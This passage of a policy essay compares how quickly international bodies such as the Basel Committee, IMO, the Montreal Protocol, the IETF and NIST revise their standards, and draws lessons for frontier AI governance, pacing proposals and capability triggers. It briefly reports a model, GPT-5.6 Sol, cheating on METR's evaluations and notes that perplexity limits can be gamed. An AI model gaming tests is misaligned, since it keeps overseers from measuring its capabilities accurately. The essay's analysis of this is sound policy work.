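| December 2022 | Basel standard | $0.8 trillion | $140 billion |
| July 2023 | FSB framework | $1.2 trillion | $130 billion |
| July 2024 | Basel amendments | $2.4 trillion | $160 billion |
| November 2025 | Start of expedited Basel review | $3.1 trillion | $300 billion |

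Between the first Basel statement and the standard, the value of stablecoins doubled about every eight months, similar to METR's 2025 long-run estimate of the doubling time for AI models' time horizon. The Committee agreed on a text despite this growth. In the 35 months between the text and the review, the value of stablecoins only slightly more than doubled, so growth alone cannot explain why the standard became outdated. The uses companies found for public blockchains and the American government's new attitude mattered more.

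If the time horizon of AI models doubles every 129 days, it will grow about 300-fold in 35 months, although a coin's market value and a model's abilities are different kinds of quantity.

National and regional laws offer another comparison. The table counts from the first formal draft of each set of rules:

| Rules | First draft | Final text | Start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's stablecoin law | March 2022 | June 2022 | June 2023 | 15 months |
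| US GENIUS Act | February 2025 | July 2025 | January 2027 at the latest | 23 months |
| Stablecoin rules in the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation | September 2020 | May 2023 | June 2024 | 45 months |
| Basel standard | June 2021 | December 2022 | January 2026 | 55 months |

The Basel Committee agreed on its text faster than the EU did, even though the Committee needed consensus and the EU could decide by majority. The Committee fell behind afterwards, because two-thirds of its 55 months came after the text was final. The comparison makes the United States look faster than it was, because members of Congress had been introducing stablecoin bills since 2020 without passing them. The laws also mainly regulate the companies that issue coins or provide crypto services, while the Basel standard regulates banks that hold them, so neither can replace the other.

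The order of events still mattered because the Committee wrote its stablecoin rules before most governments had decided how to supervise issuers. When the United States did decide, it had to choose between its new policy and the Committee's international rules, which treated many of the coins it was licensing as nearly worthless collateral for banks.

### Whether regulators were early or late

There is a strong case that regulators acted early on banks' holdings of crypto-assets. The Basel Committee issued its first warning when stablecoins were worth about $3 billion, and it agreed on a standard before banks had bought many crypto-assets. By contrast, it began the capital work that led to Basel I only after the debt crisis had raised doubts about large lenders.

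The standard may have worked before it took effect. According to Bloomberg Law, senior finance executives said banks largely read it as a signal to avoid crypto. If so, a consensus standard can influence firms years before it binds them, and measuring the delay up to the start date overstates it. But American regulators were also warning banks about crypto-assets in early 2023, and many banks may have had little interest in them anyway, so banks' low exposures do not show how much the standard contributed.

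Because regulators acted early, they also had to guess where the damage would occur. Silvergate, a California bank that served crypto companies, lost about two-thirds of those companies' deposits in the last quarter of 2022 and soon closed. In March 2023, a bank's failure hurt a stablecoin. Circle had $3.3 billion of USDC's reserves at Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed, and the coin briefly fell below 90 cents. Neither episode came from a bank holding too many crypto-assets, so the capital charge for Group 2 crypto-assets would not have prevented either one. Rules on liquidity and on issuers' reserves were more relevant.

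The case that regulators were late rests mostly on stablecoins and digital versions of ordinary assets. The World Federation of Exchanges' April 2026 letter, *WFE Position on the Targeted Review of the Committee's Prudential Standard*, called the move of traditional assets onto digital ledgers a natural evolution of capital markets. Exchanges have a commercial interest in that view, but large banks and asset managers were already acting on it before the standard applied. If a rule treats such assets as if they could lose all their value because of the network they use, banks have a reason to leave the business to companies outside the Basel rules.

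The standard looks outdated partly because of politics, however, and not only because the technology changed. The United States agreed to it in 2022 but changed its policy after the 2024 election. Had the election gone the other way, the same text might have seemed cautious instead of outdated. Faster drafting by the Committee would not have protected the standard from a powerful member's change of policy.

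On balance, regulators noticed the risk early but were slow to revise their response. Starting early helped with assets like bitcoin, whose main risk was already clear. For stablecoins, the Basel Committee knew in 2023 that the technology might soon improve, but it based their treatment on that year's technology and set no date to reconsider public blockchains.

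## Amendment procedures that do not wait for every member

Other international bodies can update technical rules faster than the Basel Committee can revise its crypto-asset standard. Some bind countries to changes they never formally accepted, and others publish temporary texts that need less support.

### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency for shipping. Its main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), covers matters such as ship construction, fire protection and lifeboats. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member countries had formally accepted it. Members adopted amendments in six different years from 1966 to 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

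In 1974 the members agreed on a new convention that reversed the default. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough countries object. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces the procedure:

1. IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. The parties to the convention adopt it in that committee by a two-thirds majority of those voting.
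3. Governments have two years to object. The same majority can shorten this to one year.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that did not object.

The shortest possible time is therefore 18 months from adoption, or 24 months from the circulation of the proposal. Amendments now generally take effect 18 to 24 months after adoption. But the new convention itself needed ordinary ratification and took effect only in May 1980, so the 1966 improvements it incorporated took about 14 years to become binding.

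Countries could accept this procedure because it applied only to the technical annex, and not to all of it. Changes to the convention's articles still need active acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. A country that objects in time is not bound, and any country can give itself up to a year longer to comply. Objecting has a drawback, though, because other countries need not recognise the objector's ship certificates on that point, and ships have to enter foreign ports.

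IMO has since chosen to use the procedure more slowly. In 2014 it went back to bringing most SOLAS amendments into force only every four years (IMO, *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention*, 2014). An amendment adopted less than 18 months before one of these dates must wait for the next, so the wait ranges from 18 to 66 months and averages 42 if adoptions are spread evenly. IMO can act sooner after a serious accident, and some codes, such as the one on dangerous goods, have their own cycles.

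*IMO MSC 111*, a summary by the ship-certification company DNV, says that amendments on lifeboat testing from May 2026 take effect in January 2028, 19 months later. But a change to ship-tracking rules that was due for adoption in December 2026 may not take effect until January 2032.

Tacit acceptance also does not speed up drafting. IMO put autonomous ships on its agenda in 2017 and adopted a safety code for them in May 2026. The code is voluntary, so it could take effect on 1 July, less than six weeks later. DNV reports that a mandatory version will follow in 2032 at the earliest, after governments have gained experience with the voluntary one.

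### A subject too big for the procedure

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework shows that using a technical procedure for a major political decision can lead to a dispute. The framework would require ships to use cleaner fuels or pay for their excess emissions. Members approved a draft in April 2025 as an amendment to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. MARPOL also uses tacit acceptance, and its amendments take effect at least 16 months after adoption.

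When members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) met in October 2025 to adopt the Net-Zero Framework, some countries proposed requiring explicit rather than tacit acceptance. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping trade association BIMCO, reports that tacit acceptance had been the norm for 50 years and that the change would have left the start date uncertain. Members never voted on the proposal, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49 (DNV, *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*). Three uncontroversial amendments in the same package were also delayed.

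In December 2026 the members again did not vote on the framework. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that they agreed on an outline for a new text, which would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned. IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision could make it harder to agree on guidelines and verification later. *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (Carbon Brief, 2026) describes several ways the outline is weaker than the original framework, although most countries backed the original.

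Tacit acceptance may have made the fight over adoption harder. Once members had adopted the framework, opponents would have needed objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half the world's tonnage, to stop it, so they had a strong reason to block it before adoption.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has a procedure for tightening its limits that is faster and stricter than tacit acceptance. The parties can change the amount and timing of cuts in any chemical already on the treaty's lists. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The change binds every party, with no right to opt out, normally six months after the official notice is sent.

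Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In London in June 1990, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, after eight months, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took effect in August 1992, after 25 months, but only for early ratifiers such as Canada. ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* records that Brunei joined it in 2009. According to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, the Kigali Amendment of October 2016 took 26 months to take effect, while the adjustment agreed in Quito in November 2018 took seven.

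The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The first two made the biggest difference. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the late 1990s. After the adjustments of 1990 and 1992, they had to stop almost entirely by 1996.

So far the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably encouraged compromise. Countries accepted the risk of being outvoted because they had already ratified a treaty that listed the chemicals and set out the procedure, and because expert panels assess the science at least every four years. Poorer countries also received more time and money to comply. The voting rule originally required the two-thirds to represent half of the world's consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries.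 To suit poorer countries, the London amendment replaced this requirement with the two separate majorities.

### Rough consensus and temporary standards

The IETF, which writes Internet standards, was not established by treaty. Its motto, from a 1992 speech by the computer scientist David Clark, is "rough consensus and running code". Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that a working group has rough consensus once it has properly addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. The number of people on each side does not decide the matter. Sometimes participants hum for or against a proposal so that the chair can judge where the disagreement lies. Anyone who thinks the chair has misjudged the consensus can appeal.

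"Running code" means that engineers test a proposal by building it. To reach the IETF's highest level, a standard needs at least two independent implementations that work together. Companies often use a technology before the IETF finishes standardizing it. Google announced QUIC, a faster way to load web pages, in 2013. The IETF started a working group on it in 2016 and published the standard in May 2021. The losing side can accept rough consensus because nobody has to use the result. Rough consensus is not especially fast, though, as Simcoe's data on delays showed.

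The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) usually need about three years for a full standard. They have several shorter routes:

| Route | Approval | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track | Two-thirds of participating countries in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against, as for a full standard | An existing text skips the drafting stages and goes to a ballot of about five months, including translation |
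| Technical Specification | Two-thirds of the committee's participating countries that vote | The final rounds of national voting; review after three years |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | A simple majority of those countries | Most of the process; expires after three years unless renewed once |

A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is easier to approve because it expires. ISO and IEC also allow competing specifications on the same subject, so a company whose proposal loses can still publish its own and has much less reason to hold out. In January 2019 ISO published a PAS on the safety of driver-assistance systems, covering accidents caused by sensors or software misinterpreting the road rather than by a malfunction. The full standard followed in June 2022, so the PAS gave carmakers common guidance about three and a half years earlier.

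The fast track works less well for contested texts. In December 2006 the standards body Ecma International submitted Microsoft's format for office documents, a specification of more than 6,000 pages. It failed the first ballot in 2007 and passed in 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela then appealed. ISO and IEC published it in November 2008, 23 months after submission.

### How the Basel Committee makes small changes

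The Basel Committee can also clarify a standard or make limited changes to it without negotiating a new one. It publishes answers to frequently asked questions, which explain how to read a rule without formally changing it. It can also issue technical amendments. In June 2020 it proposed one for securitisations of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying, because the existing formula did not suit such securitisations, and it finished the text that November.

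An interim standard goes further. After the 2008 crisis, G20 leaders wanted most standard derivatives to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and absorb the loss if one defaults. Banks then needed capital rules for their exposures to the clearing houses. The Committee proposed rules in December 2010 and published an interim version in July 2012, due to take effect in January 2013. A typical trade exposure got a risk weight of only 2%, so $100 million required $160,000 of capital. The Committee allowed two methods for calculating capital against banks' contributions to a clearing house's default fund, which covers losses when one of its members fails.

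In April 2014 the Committee replaced the interim rule, which allowed two methods, with a final standard that had a single method and was due to take effect in January 2017. Without the interim rule, the Basel framework would have had no tailored treatment for four more years. Members could accept two methods more easily because they knew they would return to the question. But an interim standard shortens only the negotiation, and national adoption can still be slow. American agencies did not adopt the revised treatment until November 2019, more than five years after the final text.

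### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The amendment procedures in shipping and the Montreal Protocol could bind countries quickly because those countries had already ratified a treaty. No comparable treaty on frontier AI includes both the United States and China. Governments' AI safety institutes formed a network in 2024. It has run joint tests and could draft common methods, but it cannot oblige anyone to use them.

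Some proposed AI treaties are designed to be updated. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold, mandatory audits and a structure that can adapt to new research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would cap the computing power used for training and give a technical body a role in revising the limits. Revisions would matter because a fixed cap allows more capable models as training methods improve. But lowering a cap could end a company's largest projects, so it would resemble the Net-Zero Framework more than a change to lifeboat tests.

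A narrower procedure has a better chance. Reporting templates are the easiest case, because changing a form adds little work for companies. For example, after METR's trouble with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an updated template could require developers to report results under each way of counting attempts to cheat. Evaluation methods are harder, because a test can determine whether a company may release a model. Governments could therefore let the tests change by tacit acceptance but require active agreement to change the consequences of failing them.

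The deadlines would have to be much shorter than in existing treaties. The last column assumes that the time horizon doubles every 129 days:

| Procedure | From circulated proposal to effect | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAS, at its fastest | 24 months | 50-fold |
| Montreal adjustment, at its usual pace | 14 months | 10-fold |
| 30 days to review, 60 to object, 30 to prepare | 4 months | 2-fold |

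To remain useful for six months after taking effect, a test adopted on the four-month schedule would have to reach five times as far as the best model at the time of the proposal. On the fastest SOLAS schedule, it would have to reach about 130 times as far.

A small country may lack the experts to examine a new test in 90 days, so its silence might only mean that nobody there had read the proposal. As a partial safeguard, governments could adapt the IETF's requirement for running code and consider a new method only after two independent evaluators have tried it on the same models and obtained similar results. Governments should circulate the method without the test questions, since developers could train their models on leaked questions. An expiry date, as for a PAS, would force a review, but the old test should remain in use until members agree on a new one, or a deadlock would leave them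 with none.

The objection rule is the hardest part to design. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in its data set and China about 15%. If countries copied the shipping rule and counted computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could block any amendment alone and China could not. If they copied the Montreal rule and put only those two countries in one of the groups, each would have a veto, because a majority of two countries requires both. A rule that let other countries outvote them might give either one a reason to leave. Even with a veto, a government would have to object openly by a set date under tacit acceptance, so it could not delay a change just by failing to respond.

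A right to opt out would also be riskier for AI than for shipping, where one country's exemption affects only its own ships. If the country that hosts a leading developer opted out of a test, much of the frontier would be exempt. Even a one-year exemption would be long enough for models' time horizon to grow sevenfold. Other countries could refuse to recognise the developer's safety reports, as they can with ship certificates, but this would give them little leverage over models the developer used only internally.

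Finally, national law would have to refer to the current version of the tests, or each update would have to be written into national law separately. American law does something similar for ozone, where Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to tighten its rules whenever the Montreal Protocol set a faster schedule. But in 2006 a US appeals court ruled that later decisions by the Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were not enforceable American law, partly because Congress might not be allowed to hand such power to an international body. An AI treaty would therefore need to specify which annexes can change and how, and legislatures would have to accept that arrangement before the first update.

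## Standards and triggers agreed before they are needed

Even a fast amendment procedure starts only after someone has noticed a problem. Another strategy is to finish the slow stages early, so that little is left to do when a problem arises. Cryptographers did this for encryption, and the Basel Committee did it for one part of Basel III. Since 2023, AI companies have tried something similar by making promises that take effect once a model reaches a certain level of ability.

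### Encryption that resists quantum computers

When two computers connect over the Internet, they use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key that eavesdroppers cannot work out. The usual methods rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. Nobody has built one large enough, but spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them if one is built.

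The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for when to start preparing. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, switching to new encryption takes *y* years, and a suitable quantum computer is *z* years away. If writing the new standard takes another *w* years, the data is safe only if:

*w + x + y < z*

If the standard takes 8 years to develop, the information must stay secret for 10 years, and the switch takes 6 years, work has to begin 24 years before the machine exists. If the standard is already finished, the 8 years for developing it (*w*) are no longer needed, and the lead time falls to 16 years.

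The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, started early for this reason. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* gives the dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Formal call for proposals |
| December 2017 | NIST accepts 69 submissions as complete |
| January 2019 | 26 candidates remain |
| July 2020 | 7 finalists and 8 alternates remain |
| July 2022 | NIST chooses the first algorithms to standardise |
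| August 2023 | Three drafts open for public comment |
| August 2024 | Three final standards |

NIST's *Announcing Approval of Three Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) describes the three standards, one for agreeing on a secret key and two for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it.

NIST took 92 months from call to final text, 1.5 times as long as the Basel II negotiation, although it did not need other countries' consent. It spent much of that time letting researchers attack the candidates. A mailing-list post, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, argued that the competition was too long and that NIST should have picked the most promising candidates. But an earlier choice could have turned Rainbow or SIKE into a standard before researchers broke them. In 2022 a researcher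 broke Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, in a weekend on a laptop, and others broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering, within weeks of the July announcement.

### The disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards, which rely on different mathematics.

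Governments had already begun to react. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the switch to post-quantum encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies called for organisations to adopt it "as soon as possible". Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

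They could do this because the standards were finished. If NIST had waited until December 2026 to issue its call and had taken as long, the final texts would have arrived in August 2034. The switch was also under way. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that about 70% of British Internet traffic already used post-quantum encryption.

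The disclosure changed official deadlines less than it changed companies' plans. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, had already required federal agencies to switch their most important systems by the end of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures. The previous target was 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept its 2030 date for the highest-priority systems, though its chief technology officer said such deadlines "aren't optional". Switching later cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded.

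The new standards may also have problems. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattices, the type of mathematics behind two of the three. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calculated that breaking even the weakest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is impractical. (The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms.) But the group expects the attack to improve, and recommends continuing the switch, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and building systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

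Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's advisory gave the ability to replace encryption the same importance as its strength. A standard prepared in advance can become outdated before it is needed, so the systems that use it need to be easy to change.

Encryption is also an unusually favourable case, because a bank that adopts stronger encryption protects itself and loses little business to rivals that wait. A bank that holds more capital, or an AI company that delays a model, may lose a lot of business.

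### The countercyclical buffer

The Basel Committee had to deal with that rivalry when it designed the countercyclical capital buffer, part of Basel III. Banks build up this extra capital when lending grows dangerously fast and can use it when the boom ends. In 2010, the members agreed on a range of 0 to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and each country's authority sets its own rate within that range. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect immediately.

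The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) includes a common formula as a starting point. Authorities compare credit to households and companies, as a percentage of GDP, with its long-term trend. The difference is the gap. If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the suggested buffer is zero, and if it is above 10, the suggestion is 2.5%. In between:

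*buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8*

If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the formula gives a suggested buffer of 1.25%. Authorities can depart from the formula, an approach the European Central Bank (ECB, 2019) calls "guided discretion".

The other countries then apply the rate to their own banks' lending in that country. A bank with three-quarters of its loans in a country with a 2% buffer and the rest in a country without one needs a buffer of 1.5%. Foreign banks therefore cannot undercut local ones by ignoring the local buffer, and a country can raise its rate without waiting for others to do the same. Other members are not required to apply the part of a rate above 2.5%.

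The rules took effect in stages between January 2016 and January 2019, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2019). When Covid-19 arrived, most members still had their buffers at zero, and the United States had never used its own. Britain, Sweden and Hong Kong cut theirs without needing the Basel Committee to meet. The Bank of England cut the British buffer from 1% to zero on 11 March 2020, the day the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Within a week, Sweden had cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero and Hong Kong from 2% to 1%.

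Authorities that had buffers found them helpful, according to MLex's *Countercyclical capital buffers are useful tool for stability, Basel Committee says* (2024). Countries without buffers had nothing to release. It is hard to tell how much releasing the buffers increased lending, because governments guaranteed loans and central banks lent cheaply at the same time.

The formula was also poorly suited to the pandemic. If credit stays at 150 and GDP falls from 100 to 90, the ratio rises from 150% to 167%, and the formula alone would call for the maximum buffer just when banks need relief. The Committee had warned about this in 2010 and told authorities to use their judgement. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap as a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many past crises, but credit data cannot be used to predict a virus.

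Many authorities have since relied less on the trigger. The Basel Committee (2024) reported that a growing number now keep a buffer in place even when risks are neither high nor low, so that they can release it whatever the cause of the next crisis.

### If-then commitments by AI companies

An if-then commitment specifies which safeguard is required if a model has a particular ability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help someone with little training make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without strong protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and more companies promised policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

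Agreeing on triggers in advance is attractive because people who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous can still agree on what to do if it is. A company that thinks a danger is decades away gives up little by promising to act if it appears. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

Some of these commitments have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold for help with weapons. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

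But the companies write the conditions, judge whether a model meets them and can change the consequences. OpenAI's 2023 policy barred it from further developing a model that was still "critical" after safeguards. The 2025 version let development continue once the company had worked out adequate safeguards. Days before Anthropic applied its security requirements to Opus 4, it narrowed them so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

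Some revisions to companies' safety commitments resemble the delays over Basel III, when countries waited for one another to act. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would let less careful ones set the pace. A promise that binds only one company is hardest to keep when the danger is close and rivals continue. The Basel buffer avoids some of this problem because other countries have agreed to honour it.

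### Proposals to pace the frontier

In 2026 employees of AI companies began to ask for triggers that would bind all the companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone would have to build these tools before any agreement could use them.

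Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require them to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company, and it would allow the government to block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

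At the current pace, the time horizon of frontier models grows by about 40% in 60 days and 60% in 90. How much the wait would slow AI development depends on how often it applies. If a company built a much stronger model every eight months and could do no other useful work during the wait, a wait of two to three months would slow its progress by 20 to 27%. In practice, the company could plan experiments or build data centres while it waited, so the effect would be smaller.

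The wait is long enough for METR to test a model but too short for governments to negotiate a response to a bad result. The Basel Committee would meet at most once in that time. The wait would therefore be most useful if governments had already agreed which results justify blocking the next step.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text probabilities of *p₁* to *pₙ*,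 then:

*perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)*

If a model assigns probabilities of ½ and ⅛ to two words, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and it has tended to fall smoothly as companies use more computing power for training. A developer can therefore estimate before a training run whether the model will reach a limit. This is harder to do with most tests of dangerous abilities.

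Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, such as working code, instead of for predicting text. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks while barely changing its perplexity. A company could also stay within a limit by making its model worse at predicting ordinary text without weakening the abilities that matter.

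These are strong objections to using perplexity alone. The training-compute thresholds had a similar weakness, because they ignored the reasoning that models do after training. It is also unclear how perplexity could measure how far a model exceeds people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even fairly small models of the time predicted text better than people, although people were much more capable overall. Perplexity might still work as a first filter, like the compute thresholds.

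Limits that change over time create another difficulty, because companies or governments may have to negotiate each new limit as models approach it rather than in advance. They could avoid this by agreeing at the start on the whole series of limits and on who may adjust them.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Basel II gives some reason for this worry, because large banks got involved early and won lower requirements on several points. Anthropic or OpenAI could also afford costly assessments more easily than a small rival could. But a wait that applies only to much stronger models would mainly slow the leaders and give others time to catch up. The risk of capture is greater in choosing the yardstick and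 the safeguards, because governments may depend on the companies' expertise for those choices.

### Setting a trigger early enough

A trigger has to be measurable, and it is often doubtful whether triggers for AI are. If a rule had required new safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been either well below the limit, at 11 hours, or well above it, at 71 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat.

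The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for the response. If a safeguard takes *s* months to build and the ability doubles every *d* months, work on it must begin when models reach this fraction of the dangerous level:

*warning level = 1 / 2^(s/d)*

If a safeguard takes a year to build and the doubling time is 129 days, the warning level is about one-seventh of the dangerous level. If a model could also arrive seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did on cybersecurity tests, the warning level falls to about 1/22. A trigger set that low will sometimes make companies prepare for dangers that never appear. Building the safeguard in advance reduces *s* and allows a higher trigger.

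The Basel Committee gave banks a year's notice of increases in capital requirements but made cuts immediate, because banks need time to raise capital and quick relief in a crisis. An AI trigger should probably work the other way round, with new restrictions applying at once, using existing safeguards, and regulators lifting them only after testing.

The hardest requirement is to foresee the danger. NIST prepared for quantum computers, but AI found the weaknesses announced in December 2026. The Basel Committee designed its capital buffer for credit booms, but authorities first released it on a large scale in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. The preparation still helped, because new encryption and spare capital were useful against more than one danger.

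Some AI safeguards are similarly general. Secure storage of model weights, a tested way to shut a model down and the ability to limit who can use it would help against cyberattacks, biological threats and dangers nobody had listed. Governments could require these safeguards of every leading developer in ordinary times, as more countries now do with the buffer, and reserve triggers for more expensive steps, such as stopping a training run.

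## The quick international AI agreements of 2023 to 2025 and what became of them

The if-then commitments that companies made in Seoul were among a series of early agreements on advanced AI that governments and developers produced from July 2023. Most took about six months or less. The Basel Committee took 27 months to produce Basel III, even though a financial crisis made the work urgent.

For each instrument, the table shows the time from the first public step to the text and what remained of the instrument in late 2026. Two entries are American rather than international, but other governments built on both.

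| Instrument | From first step to text | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| White House company commitments | May to July 2023, under 3 months | No official body checks them |
| US executive order on AI | July to October 2023, 3 months | Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| G7 code of conduct | May to October 2023, 5 months | In use, with 35 reports from organisations in 2026 |
| Bletchley Declaration | June to November 2023, 5 months | The summits continued with different aims |
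| Seoul company commitments | November 2023 to May 2024, under 7 months | 12 of 20 signers had published safety frameworks by 2025, and some have since loosened them |
| Network of AI safety institutes | May to November 2024, 6 months | Active under a new name |
| Council of Europe convention | April 2022 to May 2024, 25 months | Needs five ratifications and had none at the end of 2025 |

The slowest instrument is also the only treaty.

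### Why the texts came so quickly

The drafters usually built on earlier work. On 21 July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect model weights and share information about risks. At their Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders of the G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies, had told ministers to hold discussions on generative AI "by the end of this year". The G7 (2023) announced a code of conduct for developers on 30 October. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, describes the code as building on the White House commitments. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI process*, also found that the code closely matched policies G7 members already had.

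The political calendar also sped up agreement. The British government had announced in June that it would host a summit on AI safety, and it set the dates for 1 and 2 November. The G7 leaders finished their code two days before the summit began. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted that President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI the same day. A fixed date had similarly sped up agreement on Basel III.

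But drafts and deadlines would have been less effective if the agreements had been more demanding. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is "voluntary guidance". It lists 11 actions, such as finding and reducing risks before release and working towards incident reporting. It doesn't define an unacceptable level of risk or name anyone to check whether companies comply.

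At the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to keep working together on the problem. The next day, a smaller group that did not include China issued a separate statement with a more specific plan to let governments test models before release.

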